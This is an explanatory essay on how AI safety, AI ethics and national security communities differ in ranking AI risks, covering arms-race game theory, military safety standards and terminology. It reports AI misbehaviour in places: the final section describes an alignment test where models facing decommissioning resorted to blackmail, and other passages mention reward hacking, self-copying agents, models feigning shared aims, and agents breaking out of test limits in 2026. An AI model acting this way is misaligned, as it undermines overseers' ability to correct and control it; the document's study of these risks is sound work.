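# How national security, AI safety and AI ethics communities differ over the risks of AI, and what has been tried to connect them

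## The communities and the words they use

Three communities of specialists work, mostly separately, on the risks of artificial intelligence. The AI safety community consists of researchers and organisations mainly concerned with accidents, misuse and loss of control of advanced AI, including catastrophes. The AI ethics community consists of researchers, lawyers and campaigners mainly concerned with rights, accountability, discrimination, surveillance and harm to civilians. The national security community consists of military, intelligence, diplomatic and defence-research professionals whose job is to protect a state against adversaries.

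All three communities now deal with the same products, often models from the same few companies. They disagree about which dangers to address first, what counts as evidence and who should decide. Some of that disagreement comes from what people believe, and some may come from what their institutions reward and permit. The difference matters to anyone trying to bring them together, because a good argument can change people's beliefs but not their institutions' budgets or secrecy rules.

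### Who belongs, who pays, what counts as success

The safety community started with a small circle of theorists. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more capable than people and the chance that such machines would cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned that worry into a list of engineering problems, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to collect its reward without doing the intended task.

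Many people in AI safety today have a background in computer science or mathematics and work at AI companies, universities, non-profits or government institutes. Their funding comes from AI companies, governments and philanthropists, above all Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money and careers do the most good. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) recounts critics' claims that this link has made the community ideologically uniform and shut out people who do not belong to the in-group. For safety researchers, success means having good evidence that a powerful system will stay within the limits its makers set. Ultimately, it means preventing a catastrophe, which is hard to measure.

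AI ethics grew out of the study of algorithms already in use, and it gained momentum as those systems began to do visible harm. Its researchers and advocates come from law, philosophy, the social sciences and computer science. They work mostly in universities, campaign groups and company "responsible AI" teams, and have their own conferences, such as FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame the institutions around the system, which feed old injustices into it and spread them. People in AI ethics count it as success when those affected by a system can contest its decisions, when someone is held responsible for the damage, and sometimes when nobody uses the system at all.

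It is much less clear who funds AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the published research in both fields, says that funding heavily influences the split between them but leaves the analysis of funding to sociologists.

The ethics community also includes people who may never have attended an AI conference, among them humanitarian lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and disarmament campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots. They work with treaty text, and their goal is a rule that binds states.

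National security professionals work for the state or its contractors, with funding approved by legislatures. They train in staff colleges, intelligence services, engineering and law, and many cannot publish what they know. They define success as deterring or winning wars. The US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, made this measurable in a January 2026 strategy memorandum. The Secretary of War ordered monthly reports on how fast the department's leading AI projects reach users, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

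Not everyone in uniform holds the view in that sentence. A commander wants a tool that works immediately, while a weapons tester looks for ways it fails. An intelligence analyst wants to know where a claim came from, and an arms controller may count it a success to limit weapons that the commander would like to have. The Secretary's memorandum itself lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to be removed, and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not in statute. About seven months earlier, in *National Security & Defense*, a talk to AI safety researchers and defence analysts in Washington, Steve Kelly (2025) described the American military as adopting AI cautiously and step by step. He also asked whether AI might itself threaten national security, and urged his listeners to plan for loss of control. So at least one security specialist shares safety researchers' concern about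 loss of control, regardless of what the department measures.

Some people belong to two groups. Shalaleh Rismani is a core writer of the main international review of AI risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and also one of Bo's co-authors in a study that treats safety and ethics as one field. How common this is depends on the measure. Of 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 51 per cent had used terms from both fields. A single stray keyword is enough to put a safety researcher in this mixed group, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on the overlap.

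Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from across safety and ethics. Thirty-two called their work technical, 26 sociotechnical (the study of systems together with the people around them), 25 governance and 10 normative (roughly, philosophical). About 71 per cent worked in academia and 91 per cent lived in North America or Europe. The team recruited mainly through one conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the sample does not show the true proportions of either community.

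### How they came to share the same systems

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in the 2010s, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026, Stop Killer Robots said the talks had gone on for 13 years, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The treaty's members decide by consensus. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, Khaama Press reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The November conference produced a two-year mandate to draw up an instrument that may or may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*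 (2026). Even people who want the same treaty can judge the same result differently, depending on whether their job is to keep the talks going or to protect civilians.

In those years the communities mostly dealt with different systems. Ethics researchers studied systems that scored people or recognised their faces, safety researchers often wrote about systems that did not yet exist, and armed forces bought software for single tasks, such as the analysis of drone footage in the Pentagon's Project Maven. General-purpose models, which reached the wider public with ChatGPT in late 2022, changed that because the same model can draft a tenancy letter and an intelligence summary. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans to run commercial language models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified American military networks.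 In a memorandum, the Secretary of War promises leading commercial models to three million military and civilian staff.

The communities shared systems but remained divided. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes safety and ethics researchers in 2023 as highly fractured, often opposing camps that argued on social media, at conferences and in public wagers.

### Safety and security

In engineering, safety concerns harm that nobody intends, while security concerns harm by an adversary. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) illustrate the difference in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. If noise changes a letter, Bob's own calculation no longer matches the checksum, so he knows something went wrong. If Eve makes the same change on purpose, she can also replace the checksum with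 a new one that matches, and Bob notices nothing. To detect her change, Alice and Bob need a secret key.

Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows an even shorter version from the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety is about what a system may do to its surroundings and security is about what the surroundings may do to the system. The two often interact. Zhao imagines a self-driving car whose maker has shown that it can handle every hazard on a list. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and changes how sensitive the car's perception is. The attack invalidates the maker's safety argument, and it would not appear on any list of accidental hazards.

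Usage is looser than these definitions. The *International AI Safety Report* counts criminal use of AI as a safety matter, and the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. "Security" also has another sense in "national security", where it means protecting a state rather than a piece of software. The theft of a company's model is a failure of AI security, and it is also a national security problem if the thief works for a rival government.

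Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that this often blurs Chinese discussions of extreme risk. Zhao, of Wuhan University, proposes that engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word for protective security, for the other sense, without changing the titles of laws and standards. Kelly points out that national security in China often includes the stability of the regime. Translators therefore have to decide whether an official phrase about AI *anquan* refers to accidents, hackers or dissent.

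### Other terms of art

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the newest flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed threshold for computing power. It does not cover military uses, though it acknowledges that they matter.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. For example, a surveillance system rewarded for confirmed sightings might learn to mark doubtful ones as confirmed. Bengio and colleagues note in their definition that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Software that helps a police force follow dissidents may do exactly what the police want, and many ethics researchers would begin their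 objection with that point.

*Loss of control* means AI operating outside human control, with no reliable way to correct or stop it. An example is an AI agent that copies itself onto computers its developer cannot reach. The term often appears next to misalignment, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it. *Adversarial misuse* is deliberate use of AI by a hostile state, group or person to cause harm. It can happen even when the AI works perfectly, such as when a criminal gang has a chatbot write malware.

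Engineers and defence officials have their own term, *TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), for the defence procedures used to show that a system works as required. For a drone that recognises vehicles, verification means checking that it meets the written specification, and validation means checking that a drone built to that specification would be useful to a unit operating in fog.

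A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator of a nuclear plant, for example, would argue that the reactor will shut down if its main pump fails, and attach the test records. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the understanding of the older practice behind AI safety cases, and works through an example with two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its makers' aims.

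Any such argument depends on a *risk threshold*, the level of risk above which a system should not be built or used. Aviation regulators use a threshold of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for an aircraft system. AI companies usually base the commitments in their safety frameworks on what a model can do, which is easier to test than the probability of a disaster.

The remaining terms come from law and diplomacy. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A ship's close-in gun does this in automatic mode, because an incoming missile leaves the crew no time to decide. *International humanitarian law* is the law of armed conflict. Among other duties, it requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, act proportionately and take precautions. A commander may bomb an ammunition store, for example, but must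 call off the attack if the expected civilian deaths are excessive relative to the military gain.

A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. For example, if one country installs AI-guided missile defences, its neighbour may fear that its own missiles have become worthless and build more. *Strategic stability* is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first or escalate in a crisis. An AI that could find hidden missile submarines might weaken it, since a state that expects to lose its submarines has a motive to fire early. In a *Track II dialogue*, experts from rival states talk unofficially to inform official diplomacy. Retired American and Chinese officers might, for instance, discuss AI and nuclear command at a think tank.

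### One system, three first questions

A headquarters might use an AI to analyze drone video and intercepted calls and recommend targets to a commander, who accepts or rejects each one. The AI is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides on every strike.

A safety researcher would first ask how the system behaves on inputs unlike its training data, such as after the enemy repaints its trucks or snow falls. The researcher would also ask whether the system indicates when its outputs are uncertain, and whether training rewarded it for finding what the commander wants or for something that only looked similar.

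An ethicist would first ask who ends up on the list by mistake, and whether those mistakes affect some groups more than others. A humanitarian lawyer would want to know whether the commander has enough time and information to check for civilians, and who is responsible for a wrongful death.

A military officer would first ask whether the system finds real targets sooner than the current staff does, and whether it keeps working when the enemy jams the data links or uses decoys. The officer would also ask who has the authority to act on a recommendation.

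All of these concerns eventually lead to automation bias, the human habit of relying on a machine's output without enough scrutiny. To a safety researcher, it means oversight that exists only on paper, and to a lawyer, it means approval given without judgement. Kelly warns, from the military side, that people will trust the machine's suggestions "more and more and more" until their own ability to reason and decide declines. Of the three, however, only the officer belongs to the organisation that puts the tool into service, and the Pentagon now tracks every month how fast it deploys a set of projects, including AI support for battle decisions up to "kill chain execution".

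## Why they rank the same risks differently

The officer, the safety researcher and the lawyer could agree on a targeting tool's error rate and still disagree about whether to use it. Theorists have offered several explanations, some stronger than others.

### Accidents and adversaries

One common explanation is that safety researchers think mostly about accidents and security officials about adversaries. Testing can reduce the rate of accidents, but an opponent can study the tests and exploit whatever they don't cover. A tool that misidentifies one truck in a thousand may be useful until an enemy learns what causes the error and can reproduce it on purpose.

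But many security specialists worry about accidents. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, wrote a report about them, *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Danzig accepts that armed forces want technological superiority but denies that it is the same as security. He argues that superiority helps deter attacks but can't deter accidents. Complex, opaque technologies that interact with one another will produce accidents, surprises and sabotage. Rivals soon copy these technologies, often with lower safety standards and budgets, so a country that gets ahead also increases the number of places where someone might lose control of them.

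Danzig wanted the military to plan for accidents as well as attacks, and to help its opponents avoid accidents of their own, for example through agreed reporting systems. He saw little benefit in keeping a "human in the loop". Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based partly on an interview with him, describes a hypothetical cybersecurity AI that attributes a North Korean attack on the American power grid to Russia, leaving a human to decide whether to retaliate against the wrong country.

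A defence planner could answer that technological superiority has often proved useful. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how stealth aircraft, precision weapons and networked command helped the coalition win the ground war of the 1991 Gulf War in 100 hours. Danzig also admits that nobody can reliably estimate the risks he describes, so it is hard to say how much speed to give up to reduce them. Later, discussing AI and cyber security with ChinaTalk, he said that the Pentagon didn't need a wake-up call about AI but needed to "get out of bed". His warning about the risks and his call for urgency are compatible if attackers' tools will improve anyway and moving slowly leaves defenders exposed, but they give officials opposite advice about what to do now.

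Other defence specialists share Danzig's concern about accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines how software contributes to military accidents and describes the nuclear near misses that computerised warning systems caused during the Cold War. In *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners. Respondents ranked adversarial misuse as the top threat overall, but with nuclear weapons they feared an accident most.

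Safety researchers also worry about a thinking adversary, the AI itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a possible standoff in which people fear that a misaligned system will overpower them and the system expects them to shut it down, so each has a reason to act first. The distinction between accidents and adversaries explains a difference in emphasis between the communities, but it doesn't divide them cleanly.

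### Deploy now or wait a year

Another explanation is that security officials count losses relative to a rival, while safety researchers count losses that fall on everyone. The invented example below shows how much this choice can affect the ranking of risks.

Two rival states each have a new AI system. If a state deploys now, it has an 8 per cent chance of a failure in which it loses 100, so its expected loss is 8. A year of testing cuts the chance to 2 per cent and the expected loss to 2. If one state deploys while the other waits, the deployer has a 5 per cent chance of gaining an advantage worth L, in which case the other state loses L. The table shows one state's expected loss, so a negative number is a gain.

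| What the state does | L = 500 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, and the rival waits | 2 | 2 |
| Deploys, and the rival deploys | 8 | 8 |
| Deploys while the rival waits | −17 | 5.5 |
| Waits while the rival deploys | 27 | 4.5 |

With L at 500, a 5 per cent chance of the advantage is worth 25. Deploying alone therefore gives a state a net loss of 8 − 25 = −17, and waiting alone gives it a net loss of 2 + 25 = 27. The state does better by deploying whether its rival waits (−17 against 2) or deploys (8 against 27). Both therefore deploy and lose 8 each, when they would have lost only 2 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

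If L is 50, the same 5 per cent chance is worth only 2.5, and waiting is better whatever the rival does (2 against 5.5, or 4.5 against 8).

Deploying early adds 6 to the expected harm from failure and brings a benefit of 0.05L, either as a chance of getting ahead or as protection against being overtaken. The two are equal when 0.05L = 6, so the break-even point is L = 120.

Two officials could therefore agree on every probability and still give opposite advice, because one puts L at 100 and the other at 200. L depends partly on an official's beliefs and partly on their job, since a commander will have to answer for being overtaken and a test director for a system that fails.

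Now suppose that each failure also causes the other state a loss of 100. If both wait, each loses 4, and if both deploy, each loses 16. The two states' combined extra loss from haste doubles, from 12 to 24. But the break-even stays at 120, because a state can't prevent its rival's failures by delaying its own system. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares this collective problem to the nuclear arms race, where taking part may serve each side's short-term interests but leaves humanity worse off. A warning that a government's AI endangers the whole world may be true without changing that government's own calculation.

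Waiting becomes the better choice if a failure would do enough harm to the state itself. The break-even value of L is always 1.2 times the state's loss from a failure, so with L at 500, waiting is better once that loss exceeds about 417. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that something like this holds for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that it would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that racing towards AGI, or artificial general intelligence, isn't in any state's interest, even the likely winner's.

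Governments may disagree. In a warning quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

There is also a safety argument for racing. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country with a large lead could use part of it to make its systems safe. For example, a state that was far enough ahead could test for a year without any risk of being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would happen, because the leader might not care enough about safety to slow down, and the rival might attack before the lead became decisive.

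### The security dilemma and misperception

In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of a security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and states can't tell the difference, because even a peaceful state then has to arm itself like an aggressor.

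AI does badly on the second test. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that you can count a rival's ships and tanks, but without fighting it's very hard to know whose swarming algorithm is better. How AI does on the first test is more disputed. Some analysts fear that AI could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, but Rendall and colleagues report James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such an attempt, even by a superintelligence.

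Jervis also showed that not every security dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, in the invented example, that a state still loses 500 if it is overtaken but gains only 50 from overtaking, because it has no wish to dominate anyone. Deploying alone now means a loss of 5.5, and waiting alone a loss of 27. The state prefers to wait if it is sure its rival will wait (a loss of 2 rather than 5.5), but to deploy if it expects its rival to deploy (8 rather than 27). It prefers to deploy once it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is above about 16 per cent. Two peaceful states can therefore both deploy, and be worse off than if both had waited, because of fairly modest doubts about each other. Katzke and Futerman believe that the real contest over superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this type, and that the states could achieve mutual restraint.

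Jervis's earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), helps explain why such doubts are hard to remove. Leaders know their own intentions are peaceful and tend to assume everyone else knows it too, so they take a rival's alarm as evidence of hostility. They also tend to see the other side's behaviour as more planned and centralised than it is. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Brundage and Werner apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that if Washington gives the impression that its lead in AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power, Beijing might cut corners on safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan.

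Jervis himself raised the best objection to all this, which is that concessions can encourage an aggressive state, as they did in the 1930s, even though threats can make a frightened one more dangerous. Someone who thinks the rival is aggressive will see a year of testing as the reckless option. That disagreement is about a particular government's intentions, so better game theory won't settle it.

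Scharre describes a version of the dilemma based only on speed. Officers in the US military generally want humans to stay in control, he says, but an opponent whose machines make worse decisions faster could force them to keep up. He compares the possible result to a stock market flash crash, in which trading algorithms react to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Exchanges have circuit breakers that stop trading, but nobody has yet found a good equivalent for war.

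### Is there a race at all?

The example assumes that the rival might really deploy. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) argues that merely talking as if there were a race carries risks, as a real race would, including pressure to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. The paper also looks for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. In the example, race talk can raise both L and the expected chance that the rival deploys, and in the trust dilemma a small rise in that chance may be enough to make deploying the better choice.

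People from all three communities have made versions of this argument. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), drew on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh to warn that people in a race come to treat ethical considerations as "impediments". Scharre wrote in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush out unsafe systems. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh work at Cambridge, where safety research has a long history.

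Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the story of a US–China race to superintelligence a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, reports that China's AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. It also lists American companies that have invoked China while lobbying against regulation or for defence contracts. The article's author is his co-author, so it isn't an independent check on his view. But Scharre, who comes from the defence side, reached a related conclusion about military spending in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In 2025 he put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and said the real competition was over who could adopt it well.

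Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh grant that the rhetoric also reflects real changes in strategy, and a state doesn't need a plan for AGI to build weapons that alarm its neighbours. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races among countries instead of a single contest between the United States and China. More recently, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cited press reports that Russia had traded combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity, and that a Russian drone now in use had benefited. Such weapons are a threat whether or not anyone is racing to superintelligence, so doubts about the race weaken the case for rushing frontier models more than the case for adopting military AI.

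### Where military AI could cause a global catastrophe

Both states would suffer enormous losses in a nuclear war, so it matters much less which of them is ahead. This should make nuclear weapons common ground for people who worry about rivals and people who worry about catastrophes.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, examine two ways that military AI might lead to a global catastrophe. They find swarms of autonomous weapons concerning, but also discuss barriers and disincentives to using them on a catastrophic scale. They treat the combination of AI and nuclear weapons as more urgent. They describe six ways that AI could make nuclear escalation more likely, which involve states using it in, around or against nuclear forces and their command systems. For example, an AI that advises on missile warnings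 would be used in a command system, while one that helps hackers break into that system would be used against it.

*AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025) likewise calls the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk of military AI.

Several governments' promises to keep humans in charge of launch decisions may not be enough. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) reports concern among its advisers that AI can make the information those humans use less reliable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that AI is already entering the sensing, warning and decision-support layers of nuclear command, though not launch decisions themselves.

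Maas and colleagues list possible routes to nuclear disaster, but a list doesn't show how likely each one is, or how much AI adds to a danger that has existed since the 1940s. AI might also reduce some of the danger, for instance by helping monitor arms control agreements. Their argument is a good reason to investigate AI's effect on nuclear risk closely, but a government can't use it to estimate how much a particular restriction would reduce that risk.

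Other risks may not get enough attention from any of the communities. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that both AI safety researchers and military AI ethicists have underestimated autonomous cyber weapons that can copy themselves across networks. In their view, safety researchers describe loss of control too vaguely, while military ethicists concentrate on lethal weapons in the physical world.

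### Time, law and secrecy

People often say that the communities disagree because ethics researchers study present harms while safety researchers worry about future ones. This is partly true. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that actual suffering gets less attention while governments prepare for a superintelligence that is still theoretical.

But the explanation doesn't fit the security community well. In Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, 63 per cent of practitioners expected AGI-like systems by 2032, so many of them share the safety community's sense that time is short. It doesn't entirely fit campaigners either. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) lists environmental damage from AI's energy use among the long-term problems that talk of superintelligence pushes aside. It also cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed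 to AI safety. Much of the quarrel is therefore over which future problems get money and political attention. The line between present and future risks has also blurred since the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several developers broke out of their test limits and acted on real systems.

Legal mandates explain more of the difference in ranking. A defence ministry has to keep its state able to fight. The statutes of the Red Cross movement require the ICRC to work for the faithful application of humanitarian law. Staff at either institution may sympathise with the other's concerns, but they can't put those concerns first without neglecting their own job.

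A mandate can also change the form a concern takes. Jason Matheny studied existential risk at Oxford and by 2018 was director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He kept a checklist of six sets of questions for new programmes, which Breaking Defense reprinted from Danzig's report. The questions cover whether the United States would regret developing a technology if someone stole or copied it, and how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the programme, which is Jervis's worry. None directly covers whether the technology might fail by itself or whose rights it might violate. Matheny brought a safety researcher's caution into an intelligence agency, where his checklist expressed it mostly as questions about rivals and theft. One checklist is slim evidence, and the agency may have asked about accidents elsewhere.

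Officials have secret information that outsiders lack, and secrecy hides failures that outsiders would want to study. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation for the different rankings, because people also disagree about public documents such as China's AI plans. Secret information also doesn't always improve judgement. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks. Scharre recounts that KGB officers sent in reports because they were rewarded for doing so, and that much of the data was bogus. Few people were in a position to notice, because the evidence was classified.

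Racing tends to increase secrecy, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and secrecy makes it harder to debate publicly whether to race.

### Uses that are wrong at any price

In the invented example, a large enough benefit could outweigh any harm. On some views of rights, it is a mistake to weigh harms this way at all, and many people in AI ethics consider this objection decisive. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints", meaning limits on what anyone may do to reach a goal, however good. The law sometimes works this way too. Under the UN Convention against Torture, not even war can justify torture, so a government can't defend it by showing that the expected benefits were high.

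In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made this sort of argument about autonomous weapons. He questioned whether a machine should ever have the power of life and death over people, even if it could follow the law of war. More testing won't answer that objection. The safety researcher and the officer in the example disagree about when to deploy, but someone who agrees with Heyns thinks the state shouldn't deploy at all.

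On this view, a prohibition removes the option of deploying altogether. Adding a large penalty for violating rights to the calculation wouldn't do the same. A penalty of 100 for deploying would raise the break-even from 120 to 2,120, but a state that valued its advantage at 3,000 would still deploy. A risk threshold works more like a prohibition. A limit of 5 per cent would rule out the 8 per cent deployment whatever L was, as long as nobody raised the limit under pressure.

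The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made perhaps the most serious reply, which is that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. Soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and exhaustion. If machines did behave better, a ban would uphold a principle but lead to more civilian deaths. Humanitarian law also accepts some civilian deaths under its proportionality rule. A defender of the ban can answer that this rule has never excused everything, and that even if fewer people died, it would still be unclear who was responsible for each killing.

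Ethical objections are often about who bears the harm, rather than absolute. The table would look the same whether an expected harm of 8 fell on the state that deploys the system or on a village beneath its drones.

Keeping an absolute rule also carries risks. With L at 500, a state that refuses to deploy while its rival goes ahead faces an expected loss of 27, much of it from the chance of being overtaken. If both states keep the rule, each has an expected loss of only 2, which is one reason campaigners want a treaty rather than just national promises. According to Rodriguez's summary of her interview with Scharre, he considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, given the military incentives to build them.

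## What each side's testing methods catch and miss

In the invented example, a year of testing cut the chance of failure from 8 per cent to 2. The three communities would use very different methods to estimate those numbers. A system could pass one community's tests before anyone had looked for the problems that worry the other two.

### How the US military accepts a risk

The Pentagon's main safety standard for weapons and other equipment is MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). Engineers first list hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident. They rate how bad each accident would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and how likely it is, from frequent to improbable. A table turns each pair of ratings into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. The engineers then reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, check that their fixes work, and ask an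 official with the right authority to accept the remaining risk.

One hazard of the headquarters targeting tool is that it could label a friendly convoy as an enemy one. Someone could die, so the severity is rated catastrophic. If the engineers expect the error to happen at some point in the tool's life, the risk is rated high. If they can make it unlikely but possible, the risk is serious, and if they can reduce its probability below about one in a million, the risk is medium.

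The standard also ranks the fixes. The best is a design without the hazard, followed by changes to the design, protective devices and warnings. Procedures and training come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone when an accident could kill someone. Anyone whose main safeguard is an analyst trained to double-check the machine is therefore relying on the lowest-ranked kind of fix.

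The standard sets no maximum risk. It defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate official is willing to accept, so a programme can field a high-risk system if that official signs for it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's users must also agree, but nobody represents the civilians who live where the military will use the system.

This method addresses accidents. A "mishap" is by definition unintentional, so the standard offers little help when an enemy feeds the tool false images, or when a strike kills the people the commander meant to kill, even if the strike is unlawful. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a September 2023 amendment that added civilian harm. The Pentagon wanted safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch. The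 amendment gives engineers a reason to work on civilian harm, one of the ethics community's main concerns, although it appears in a list of design requirements that also includes pollution and noise.

AI fits less easily into MIL-STD-882E. In a 2023 presentation, Green noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. DeLuca (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in it, and that a new edition would follow if the Pentagon's standards council approved. A May 2026 supplement from the Department of the Air Force, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still referred to MIL-STD-882E.

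### What counts as catastrophic

In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software caused it to miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, classifies that accident as catastrophic, along with any other that causes a death or a loss of at least $10 million.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a five-point scale whose top level is also called "catastrophic". Here the word means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The deaths of the 28 soldiers would count only as "substantial".

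| Event | MIL-STD-882E | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A failure costs $5 million and hurts nobody | Critical | Substantial |
| A software error kills 28 soldiers | Catastrophic | Substantial |
| A disaster kills 500,000 people | Catastrophic | Severe |
| A disaster kills 2 million people | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

The different meanings of "catastrophic" can easily cause confusion. The experts estimated that, without new safeguards, most of the risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. An officer trained on the military standard might take that to mean a fatal accident. A safety researcher who hears that the Pentagon has accepted a "catastrophic" risk might assume it means something much worse than a fatal accident.

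Each scale also groups together accidents that the other separates. The military's top category includes both an accident that kills one mechanic and one that destroys a city. If both are improbable, both get a medium risk level, unless the programme has obtained approval for its own definitions. The experts' scale separates those two but puts one casualty and 99 in the same category, a difference that a test director can't ignore.

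The scales also differ in how much financial loss they rank with a death. The military standard ranks one death with $10 million, while the experts' scale ranks a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Nobody meant these as prices, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the definitions within a level may not be equivalent. But taken literally, the experts' scale would class a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody as catastrophic, but not a disaster that killed half a million people, on its death toll alone. A third scale, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), counts an event as major if it causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

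### How AI safety researchers test a model

AI safety researchers often test the model itself, before anyone has decided what to use it for. In a capability evaluation, they give it tasks that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as breaking into a computer network, and see how far it gets. Developers may commit beforehand to adding safeguards if the model's score reaches a set capability threshold. In red-teaming, people try to get harmful answers or actions out of the model. Alignment tests check whether it misbehaves when it has the opportunity. The developer may use these results as evidence in a safety case.

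CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, describes a well-known alignment test from June 2025 in which Anthropic researchers put leading models in a simulated company where they could read and send emails. In one scenario, models faced being decommissioned and discovered that an executive was having an affair, and they regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers acknowledged that a model would be unlikely to meet so many cues at once in real use. Still, the test revealed behaviour that an engineer listing the hazards of an email assistant would probably have missed.

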